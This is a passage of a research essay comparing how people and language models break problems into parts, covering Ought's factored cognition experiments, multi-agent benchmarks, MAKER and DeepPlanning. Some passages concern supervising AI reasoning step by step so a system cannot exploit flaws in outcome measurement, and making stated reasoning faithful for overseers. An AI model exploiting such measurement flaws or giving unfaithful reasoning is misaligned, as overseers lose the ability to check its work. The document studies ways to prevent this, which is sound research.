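The average run found 55.5 per cent of the human study's 26 factors, but individual runs found as few as 6 and as many as 21. Fuel prices appeared in 99 per cent of runs. The runs found an average of 62.9 per cent of the 18 factors about the transport system itself, but only 38.8 per cent of the eight about the company, such as its public image. The company factors came from a separate workshop with managers, and the model's instructions described only the transport flow, so the model had little indication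 that they mattered.

These figures are not comparable with the business students' results. The students had accepted the missing objectives as relevant. Nobody asked the Swedish team whether the model's additional factors were relevant, so the model got no credit for good factors the team had missed. The matching also favoured longer lists, because every extra factor was another chance of a match, and it treated all the human factors as equally important.

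When a run found a factor, it assigned the same role as the human study 56.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying this by the average share of factors found suggests that a typical run found, and agreed on the role of, only about three in ten of the human study's factors. Pehlke and Jansen point out that roles are sensitive to small changes in the scores, and that another group of human experts might also have disagreed with the first. That is plausible, but without a second human study we can't tell how much of the disagreement would also occur between groups of experts.

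They also had another version of GPT-5 grade each analysis out of 100. The model's analyses averaged 92.97, and the human study received 93. For completeness of factors, the model's analyses averaged 10.87 out of 12 and the human study 11, even though the model's lists lacked almost half of the human study's factors. The model may have found different factors that were just as good, or the grader, like the students with the pruned trees, may have failed to detect the omissions.

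The grades are hard to trust because the grader gave the system's analyses an average of 11.18 out of 14 for scenario design, even though the system skipped the steps of Vester's method in which analysts work through scenarios.

### When the model has to guess the rest

The way people describe a problem to a model may matter more than how well the model can list the problem's parts. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn written descriptions of planning problems into simulation models.

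One problem concerned a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. The researchers' full description had 29 components, such as the demand for electricity, the other producers' bids and the penalty for delivering less than promised. They gave the model this description in some runs and a shorter one in others. The shorter one explained how the market worked but omitted many of the details, as a client might. Each result is an average over four runs.

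| | Full description | Brief description |
|---|---|---|
| Components correct in the first reply | 28 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Components correct after corrections | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Correction rounds needed | 0.8 | 4.5 |

In the last two rows, the researchers told the model what was missing, so these rows do not show that it discovered this itself. In one run, for example, they gave it the rules for demand, the behaviour of the producers and the penalty. This worked because, as in the tests by She and colleagues, somebody already had the full answer.

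The fixed description also meant that a reasonable concern could count as a mistake. In the same run, the model suggested that some quantities Pei and colleagues had treated as constant might change over the long term. They had it remove the idea because it conflicted with their description. Someone actually deciding whether to invest in wind power might have wanted to keep it. The researchers also chose this model over a version that reasons for longer, partly because that version kept adding components that were not in the description.

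The researchers suggest that a model could help planners think of stakeholders they would otherwise overlook. Their experiment did not test this, because they told the model which two perspectives to include. For the wind-power problem, these were the producer and the market regulator.

### Why a complete list can still miss the connections

All of these studies counted parts. Few of them tested whether the connections between the parts were right.

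| Study | Who supplied the reference list | Were connections scored? | Did a longer list score better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fault tree | The researchers | No | Participants wrote no lists |
| Business students' objectives, 2008 | The researchers, with ideas from students | No | Only if the extra items matched the master list; students judged importance separately |
| Seagate executives | The executives, combined | No, although Keeney drew a diagram of them | Yes, regardless of importance |
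| Requests to add more objectives, 2010 | The researchers | No | Yes, but students also rated importance |
| GPT-5 supply-chain analyses | A human study | Only indirectly, through roles | Often, because extra factors could produce extra matches |
| ChatGPT planning models | The researchers | Partly, by running the finished program | No |

If two analysts assign the same roles to a problem's factors, that is weak evidence that they agree on how the factors are connected. Suppose both use Vester's method to study the flooded town and list the same four factors: the wall, the road, building by the river and trade in the shops. They score the connections as follows, with 0 for every pair not shown.

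| Connection | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The wall affects building by the river | 2 | 0 |
| The wall affects trade in the shops | 0 | 2 |
| The road affects building by the river | 0 | 2 |
| The road affects trade in the shops | 2 | 0 |

In both analyses, the wall and the road each have an active sum of 2 and a passive sum of 0, so both are active. Building and trade have the reverse, so both are reactive. The analysts agree on every factor and every role but share no connections. Only the first analyst would warn the council that a wall may encourage people to build where it floods. Pehlke and Jansen had their system score every pair of factors, but they did not compare those scores with the human study's.

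Pei and colleagues came closest to testing connections, because a program with the wrong connections will often give wrong results. In the electricity problem, the producers affect one another through the rule that decides which bids the market accepts. The model had listed all 29 components correctly by the end of the first step. Yet in the runs that the researchers describe in detail, its program got this rule wrong when the bids added up to more than the demand. The researchers found the error by testing the program, and one more instruction fixed it.

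Their simulation also deliberately left out the effect of the penalty for under-delivery on the wind producer's bids. The researchers had fixed the bids in advance, so raising the penalty did not change them. A real producer would probably promise less electricity if the penalty rose. Both the bids and the penalty are on the list of components, so checking the list would not reveal that the bids don't respond to the penalty.

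TaskLAMA, an older test that Google researchers published in 2024, did score connections separately. It asked language models to break everyday projects, such as planning a wedding, into steps and to say which steps had to come before others. The models of the time were fairly good at listing the steps but struggled with the order. Those results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that the two abilities can differ. Order is only one kind of connection, and a correct order would not show that the venue and the catering draw on the same budget.

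Missing a connection can matter more than missing a part. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The systems' control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system has a one in ten chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables them all, the real risk is about a hundred times higher. An engineer who listed all five systems and estimated each one's reliability correctly, but overlooked the chance of a shared fire, would miss almost all of the danger.

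The engineer could have added "shared cables" to the list, but would first have had to notice where all the cables ran.

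## Experiments with people who see only part of a problem

Unlike the people who judged fault trees and listed objectives, a worker who receives one piece of a problem may not know what the whole problem is. From 2018 to 2020, Ought ran experiments to learn whether a group could still get a task right when each person was limited in how much of it they could read or how long they could spend on it.

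### Hugh and his copies

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes an idealised version of factored cognition. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

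The questions have to get smaller as Hugh passes them on, because if he passed every question on unchanged, so would every copy, and nobody would do any work. If Hugh is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could do it if he had three simpler results. He gives each one to a copy, who proves it or splits it again. Messages travel only up and down the tree, so copies in different branches may prove the same result thousands of times.

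If the questions don't get smaller, more than one outcome can satisfy the definition. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. If every copy gives that answer, they all satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that ruling out bad outcomes of this kind would take extra work.

The strongest form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that the HCH tree answers every question correctly, given a suitable choice of human and of how long each copy may think. Ought's experiments concerned a more modest version, that people can solve complex tasks by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that are easier than the original and self-contained. A subtask is self-contained if a worker can solve it without knowing what larger task it belongs to. Someone helping with a hard physics problem would not need to know that it was about physics.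 A worker learns of a cross-cutting concern only if somebody writes it into the subtask.

Having many workers makes up for the short time each one has. In the version Ought described, each person has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 copies. One level of copies adds 25 hours of work, and a second brings the total to more than 2,500 hours, although nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes.

Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity. Together they would do about 1.1 billion days of work. He assumed that workers could pass on pointers to longer material, and added that most people were less optimistic. The person who had asked him replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

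### Why the steps should be small

For some tasks, developers have no outcomes to train a system on. Ought's examples are long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Developers can't wait 30 years to find out whether a forecast was good, but people can already judge the steps that led to it. Supervising the steps also makes it harder for a system to succeed by exploiting flaws in how people measure the outcome.

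Dividing a problem among people who each see only part of it requires steps that make sense on their own. Ought (2022) called reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful" short ones the fundamental problem. People could then demonstrate the short tasks to a machine or give feedback on them.

Ought's *AMA*, an online question session from the same year, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. One subquestion is whether the participants were blinded. That leads to the question of whether there was a placebo, and then whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Almost anyone can check an answer to that last question.

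But suppose one paragraph of the trial report describes the placebo, and another, which lists complaints, mentions that it tasted different from the drug. The worker with the first paragraph correctly answers that there was a placebo. Unless somebody asks about taste, the tree's final answer may be that the participants were blinded, even though many could have guessed which pill they had.

### Forty puzzles in ten-minute turns

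From September to November 2018, volunteers worked in relay to solve programming puzzles for Ought. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and a working program. In a simple one, the solver counts the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

The first player received only the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over both for ten minutes. This continued until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

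Together, 103 programmers worked for about 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed, but the turns were spread unevenly. Only 25 problems got at least five attempts (Ought, 2018), so the other 15 got 40 minutes at most.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. The puzzle was about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. One line of the program wrongly marked the first digit of each number as not yet used. The error remained when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure.

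Any player who inherited that line could have read it, but ten minutes was too short to understand the puzzle, the notes and the code, and also check the code. So the relay mostly tested what happens when people lack time to absorb the context, not what happens when they never receive it.

One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task, such as finding a fast way to test whether a number is prime. That task took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full puzzle.

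It is also unclear how much teamwork contributed to the four successes. In one of the solved puzzles, players visibly built on each other's work. But a critic of factored cognition said a participant had told them that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand, but even one or two such solutions would be a large share of the four successes.

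Ought was cautious about these results. Many players took several attempts to learn to set things up for the next person instead of rushing ahead. Some could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so, as Ought noted, it was hard to tell whether splitting the work had caused a failure. In its final account, Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on such puzzles. It was tentative because nobody had rigorously compared the two.

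Ought also tested a tree of questions more like HCH, using software called Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people from AI organisations worked mainly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought came to think that limiting the length of messages, for example to 400 characters, would be better than a time limit, which made everyone frantic. At the end of 2018, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

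### Judging an argument one step at a time

In the next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought asked whether judges who each saw only one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true.

The arguments were about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from several subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

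Each judge saw a single step. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given its quotations. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. For comparison, some judges saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly.

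| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. This is useful if the main aim is to avoid accepting false claims. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each row.

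For the full arguments, the rule took almost the lowest judgment of each step and accepted the step if that judgment was above 23 per cent. When the researchers used the middle judgment and raised the threshold to 75 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.55. Calling every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read, with average ratings mostly above 50 per cent even for false claims, which may be why a judgment near the lowest was a better guide than the middle one.

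The experiment also did not establish that the subclaims helped, because the difference between the last two rows is small and judges of the full arguments could see somewhat more text at some steps. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited this kind of argument. Some judges worked on several steps of the same argument, so they saw more of it than the design intended.

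### Evidence that was missing, and evidence that misled

The judges' mistakes are more informative than the scores. To study them, Ought used a rule between the two just described. Nine false claims passed under this rule, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that evidence for part of the claim was missing.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims established that the politics was the reason for the excitement, although together they seemed to support the claim.

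The expert on the other side could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. The expert could quote the review to contradict a claim, but it contained no sentence saying that the argument had skipped a step. Like the students with pruned fault trees, the judges had to notice that something was missing, and they had less information than the students because they had never seen the review.

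In other cases the evidence was there but was misleading on its own. One false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". A judge who read only these quotations could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which a reader of the whole review could tell from several scattered details, such as the fact that one of the activists had graduated from college.

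In such cases, Ought estimated that the claim was more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation alone, and less than 10 per cent likely given the full text as well. A judge who sees only the quotation and says 60 per cent is therefore making no mistake, and using more judges, or more careful ones, would not change the answer. The evidence against the quotation came from the review as a whole, which could be about 5,000 characters long, while the rebuttal was limited to 200. Quoting the line about the college graduate would have shown only that one of the activists had left school.

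The same limit made some true claims hard to defend. One review described a decent woman suffering a series of small cruelties, from a traffic jam with a smoking truck to a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph makes the film sound good, though no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. Of the 12 true claims that the method rejected under this rule, six had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a short argument.

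Ought proposed letting the opposing expert also make claims, such as "none of the activists is of school age", and support them with quotations. This would probably have helped with both examples. Ought also proposed longer arguments with simpler steps, but if one bad step is enough to reject a claim, each extra step is another chance for a sound argument to fail.

Both changes would still rely on experts who have read everything. In this experiment, Ought split up only the checking and did not test the harder question of whether people who each see one paragraph could have found the claims, the evidence and the rebuttals.

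### Do companies show that people split work badly?

A critic who had worked at several start-ups thought the relay's failure was predictable, because anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work. One of his examples is a contract drafted by a business owner who knows little law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He would expect an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better one. He thinks nobody has found a general way to close that gap, even though there is a lot of money to be made from doing so.

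He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He accepted that many tasks split well, as they do on assembly lines. But he suspected that any large, important problem contains at least one part that people cannot split without missing something crucial.

Another critic explained that this might happen because people recall much of what they know only when something prompts them. A programmer may believe that a program will run the same on Windows and on a Mac, and be mostly right, because seeing a file path will remind them of the exceptions. Similarly, someone may stay silent through most of a meeting until a colleague proposes something that failed last week. Under factored cognition, this critic wrote, you present your report and leave, so you are no longer there when your knowledge becomes relevant.

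On engineering teams, he had seen ten people build something none of them could have built alone, but only because they constantly explained things to each other. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and a laser specialist who knew nothing about the algorithm would not have found it. He expected that replacing the ten people with a hundred, each given a tenth of the time, would ruin the project.

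This second argument seems stronger because it identifies what goes wrong. It also fits most cross-cutting concerns, such as the flooded town's housing team needing 6 million pounds that another team had left over.

One person replied that companies differ from HCH in two ways. Most economic theories of why firms are inefficient depend on employees having their own interests, whereas Hugh's copies all want the same thing. Firms also have to limit how many people they employ, while HCH can add another copy whenever it needs one to coordinate the work. This person was sceptical of HCH too, but thought that companies were poor evidence against it.

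The start-up critic answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in groups of about 20 people who did share a goal. Another participant described a house whose residents trusted one another but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules. They eventually charged themselves a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID, and the arguments mostly stopped. Each resident could see from the price how much a risk would harm the others, which goodwill alone had not made clear.

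Shared goals remove one source of trouble, but people still don't know how their choices affect someone else's part of the work. For a shared budget, a price can give them that information, and it might have moved the spare 6 million to the housing team. But a price works only for concerns that somebody has already recognised and can put a number on.

The defenders also questioned what the relay could prove. Before anyone played, one of them had predicted that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder puzzles take more than 50 times as long. Copies of one worker could also agree once on a good method and all use it, while the volunteers were mostly strangers who improvised. The defenders said Ought was looking for a demanding case in which decomposition worked, because success there would support a safe way to build AI. They said it had not chosen tasks so easy that failing them would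 refute the idea.

That is a fair defence of Ought's choices, but it means the results are only weak evidence for or against the method. The relay was also small. Its 40 problems took 48 hours of work in total, less than it would take to run two of the trees Ought imagined, each with a single level of 100 helpers. In 2022, Ought described its own findings as brittle. When an experiment failed, it had been hard to tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have been a better test.

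### What carries over to language models

A language model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so the relay's main obstacle mostly disappears. Copies of the same model also have the same skills, and a developer can give all of them the same tested instructions. The relay's success rate of four in 40 is therefore almost no evidence of what a team of models would achieve.

The judges' trouble with the high-school activists does apply to models, because slow reading didn't cause it. A model given the same two quotations has the same good reason to think of teenagers. For a film review, a developer can easily fix this by putting the entire text in every brief. For a large inquiry, the full material may be too long to include, or long enough to make the model less reliable, as happened with Anchan and Sen's ledgers. Including all the material also weakens the case for small steps, because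 a person checking the answer may have to read it all too.

It is harder to say whether models would overlook missing evidence as often as the judges did. Current models may well be better at spotting a skipped step. But Ought's best rule relied on one of several people having doubts, and copies of one model are likely to share more blind spots than different people do, so if one copy misses the gap, asking six more may not help much.

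The objection about leaving the meeting early depends on how a developer builds the system. It applies directly to designs like Anthropic's in 2025, in which subagents worked in isolation. It is weaker if workers stay available and can read what the others have found. Even then, a worker has to recognise that another's finding affects its own part, and Ought's experiments gave people no chance to show how often that happens.

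Only the experts in the argument experiment read whole reviews, so nobody knows how well the judges would have done with the full text. Some of the errors that seem to come from splitting the work might be ones the judges would have made anyway.

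## Experiments that compare solving a task whole and in parts

Researchers can make the comparison that Ought's experiment lacked by giving the same language model the same task whole and in parts. They also have to track how much computation each approach uses, because a team that makes ten attempts may do better than a single attempt regardless of how it divides the work.

### A million moves without an error

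In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading models tested in 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

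*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and gave each worker a single move. The worker received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the position of every disk and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the new position of the disks, and MAKER passed both to the next worker.

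Several workers voted on each move, and MAKER accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each worker is right with probability *p* and, as the worst case, all the wrong workers give the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the right answer wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). The table shows the effect if a worker makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues observed.

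| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Voting works here because the pieces are small. If each worker had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and MAKER would almost never find three that agreed. Much of the benefit of splitting this puzzle therefore comes from making each piece easy to check.

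The calculation also assumes that workers make different mistakes. A few moves were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. MAKER discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step and supplied the strategy. They chose the strategy that models most often suggest, so a model might well have found it, but the experiment tested only whether workers could carry it out. In an early test of a more general version, agents also proposed ways to split the task and voted on them. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, another task with a clear structure.

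The position of the disks also contains everything a worker needs to know about the earlier moves. That would no longer be true if a new rule limited how many times the smallest disk could land on the middle peg. The position doesn't show that count, so no worker could tell when the limit was near. Somebody would have to notice the problem and add a running count to the handoff.

### A good split, and a system's own choice of split

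When researchers decide how to split a task, an experiment can show that splitting helps, but not that a model can choose how to split it. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, using six frameworks that automatically decide which agents to use and how to combine their work. As a baseline, they asked a single model the same question five times and took the most common answer.

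The table gives the results for GPT-5, with the cost of each run in brackets. For each task, it shows the best of the six frameworks. This makes the frameworks look better than they would in practice, because nobody would have known in advance which one to pick.

| Task | Five attempts and a vote | Best automated team | Expert's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) | – |
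| Difficult mathematics | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) | – |
| Software repairs | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) | – |
| Research in a fixed set of documents | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) | – |
| Investor puzzles | 57.0% ($478) | 63.0% ($910) | 96.5% ($555) |

Repeated attempts beat the best team on three of the first four tasks. On mathematics, the winning team cost eleven times as much as the baseline, although another framework scored 37.6 per cent and cost only about a quarter more than the baseline.

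Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the investor puzzles to suit a team. Each puzzle contains share prices and a list of trades by two to six investors. In one example, three investors have sold Nvidia shares, and the task is to find which of them could have bought the shares earliest and still made an overall profit of at least 1 per cent. One of them, George, had already earned 957 dollars on other trades, so he could have bought the Nvidia shares for slightly more than he sold them for and still reached the target. A worker assessing George therefore needs all of his trades but no other investor's.

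The expert's split follows that structure. One agent reads the puzzle and extracts the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary program runs these steps and then compares the investors' dates. The profit target affects every part, and the design passes it to each one.

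The rise from 57.0 to 96.5 per cent shows that a good split can help a lot, but splitting was not the only change. The program also took over the coordination and the final comparison, and the designers knew how to calculate the right answer because they had written the puzzles. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from shorter contexts, because Jwalapuram and colleagues give the average puzzle length as about 4,300 tokens in one place and mention more than 50,000 in another.

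A good split also needs models that can do the parts well. The same design raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, from 26.1 to 36.1 per cent, but hardly changed the score of the older GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in retrieval and calculation.

The automated frameworks often did not split the work. One framework, AFlow, produced 14 final designs, half of which just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, DyLAN, GPT-5 agents with supposedly different roles agreed immediately in more than 90 per cent of cases. The poor results are therefore good evidence against these frameworks, but only weak evidence about what a model would do if asked directly to break a problem into parts.

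### Why the same kind of team can help or hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. In the design closest to a research agent, a lead agent divides the work, checks the results and combines them.

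| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The largest loss in the study, 70 per cent, was also on the Minecraft tasks, but the agents in that team worked separately and never communicated. A program joined their outputs without comparing them. That result is weak evidence about planned decomposition, so the 50.3 per cent loss is more relevant.

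In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each Minecraft task consisted of a few dependent steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third had anything useful to do.

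The team's messages also used up its token budget. Across all the tasks, a team with a lead agent averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent 7.2. With an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, the team had roughly 170 tokens per turn and the single agent 670. Some of the team's losses may come from having too few tokens per turn to reason well, and a team with a larger budget might do better. Anthropic's team of research agents, by contrast, owed much of its success to processing far more text than a single agent.

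Kim and colleagues also counted errors in which an agent failed to use information that earlier work had established. This is the closest their study comes to measuring the loss of a cross-cutting concern. The baseline rate of these errors was 16 to 25 per cent. It fell to 8.3 per cent in teams with a lead agent, but stayed at 24.1 per cent in teams that never communicated. A lead agent can apparently catch many omissions when it combines the work, at least if the missing fact was stated earlier.

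Knowing in advance which tasks will gain from being divided would be more useful. The researchers gave each set of tasks a complexity score, but financial analysis (0.41) scored almost the same as Minecraft (0.42). After reading records of what the agents had done, they attributed the opposite results to how well the tasks could be divided. That explanation is convincing, but a planner would need to judge how well a task can be divided before starting it.

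They also fitted a formula that chose the best kind of system for 87 per cent of the held-back combinations of model and task. Those combinations came from the same sets of tasks as those used to fit the formula, and it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new set. The formula also needs the single agent's success rate, which nobody can calculate for a messy problem with no agreed answer. For tasks with an agreed answer, the most robust pattern was that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

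### Choosing how to split

A developer can ask the model whether to split a task instead of using a formula. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a choice of six methods. Some, such as reasoning step by step, use a single reply, while others have the model write separate subtasks and carry them out in further calls. After answering, the model rates its confidence in the answer, and the system tries another method if the rating is low.

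No single method was best on every task. On school mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning in one reply scored 93.5 per cent, while a network of separate subtasks scored 90.8 per cent. When the model had to write a story containing the answers to ten trivia questions, the network scored 63.9 per cent and the single reply 51.3 per cent. Looking up ten facts is easy to divide into subtasks. The score also depends on how many of the right answers appear in the story, so a story that lost its plot between subtasks could still get full marks.

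When the system chose the method, about 85 per cent of the final answers came from methods that use a single reply. On a set of programming problems, it scored 88.6 per cent and used an average of 846 tokens. When the first method was picked at random, it scored 87.2 per cent and used an average of 2,782 tokens. Choosing the method saved a lot of computation. It added little accuracy, partly because the confidence check let the system recover from a bad choice.

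Liu and colleagues also found that on mathematics problems, using a larger model helped more for carrying out the subtasks than for writing them. I do not expect that to hold for messy problems, where writing the subtasks includes deciding what matters.

Zhou and colleagues' system, ACONIC, splits a problem according to its structure. It draws the constraint graph and uses an arrangement with low treewidth to group the constraints. They tested it on logic puzzles written as stories, in which the model had to assign a value to each unknown without breaking any condition. Whenever an assignment broke a condition, the model tried again, seeing either every condition or only those in the same group as the broken one. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the comparison is unusually well controlled.

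Showing the model only the relevant group raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3 to 58.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5 to 36.5 per cent for Llama 3 70B. On a second task, turning questions into database queries, ACONIC scored 56.1 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. These are older models, but the result shows that a model can do better when information it doesn't need is removed.

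In these tests, each task came with a defined structure. Each story was built around a logical formula, and the puzzle set includes a key that links the story to the formula. A database lists its tables and the connections between them. Zhou and colleagues point out that an ordinary constraint solver could solve the logic puzzles directly, and that many practical problems are too ambiguous to write out completely as constraints.

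A later paper by two of the same researchers and others, *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model can recover the structure from a written problem. It used 200 puzzles whose solution is a route visiting every point exactly once. When a model drew the constraint graph itself, 68 per cent of the graphs were correct. When the model only described the unknowns and constraints in a fixed format, and a program drew the graph, 92.5 per cent were correct. Much of the difficulty was apparently in drawing the graph. But these puzzles state their constraints, whereas a council's request may not mention the farmers upstream.

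### Good parts and invalid plans

A plan can satisfy most of its constraints and still be useless. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to plan multi-day trips minute by minute, using databases of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A program checked each plan in eight areas, such as opening hours, travel times and cost calculations, and checked whether it met all of the traveller's personal requests. A plan counted as valid only if it passed every check.

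The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, passed 88.5 per cent of the eight general checks on average and met all the personal requests in 83.3 per cent of plans, but only 35.0 per cent of its plans were valid. Newer models have since replaced it, so this figure does not describe current models. But the gap between the scores arises mostly because failures on separate checks add up, so it could appear with any model that still makes occasional mistakes.

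If the checks were independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for three other models.

| Model | General checks passed | All personal requests met | Valid plans expected if failures are independent | Valid plans observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
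| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 10% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 2% | 5.9% |

All four models produced more valid plans than they would have if checks failed independently, so their failures tended to occur in the same plans. GPT-5.2's plans failed an average of 0.92 general checks (8 × 0.115) and 0.17 checks of personal requests, or about 1.09 in total. No plans would be valid if those failures were spread evenly, but 83 per cent would be if they were concentrated in as few plans as possible. The average score for the parts is therefore a poor guide to how many whole plans will work.

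Zhang and colleagues also examined 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors, with 101 cases, were decisions that did not fit together, such as overlapping activities. Another 86 errors involved constraints that the traveller had not mentioned, such as booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left. A single agent produced each plan, so splitting the work did not cause the failures.

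### What a known answer can test

The experiments described so far scored the result, but supervisors also want the written reasoning to reflect how a model reached its answer. A 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggests that splitting a task can help with that. It compared step-by-step reasoning in one reply with subquestions that a model answered in separate contexts. Answering the subquestions separately made the stated reasoning more faithful but the final answers somewhat less accurate. The models are long out of date, but the trade-off is still relevant to factored cognition, where a supervisor may accept a slightly worse answer in return for reasoning that people can check.

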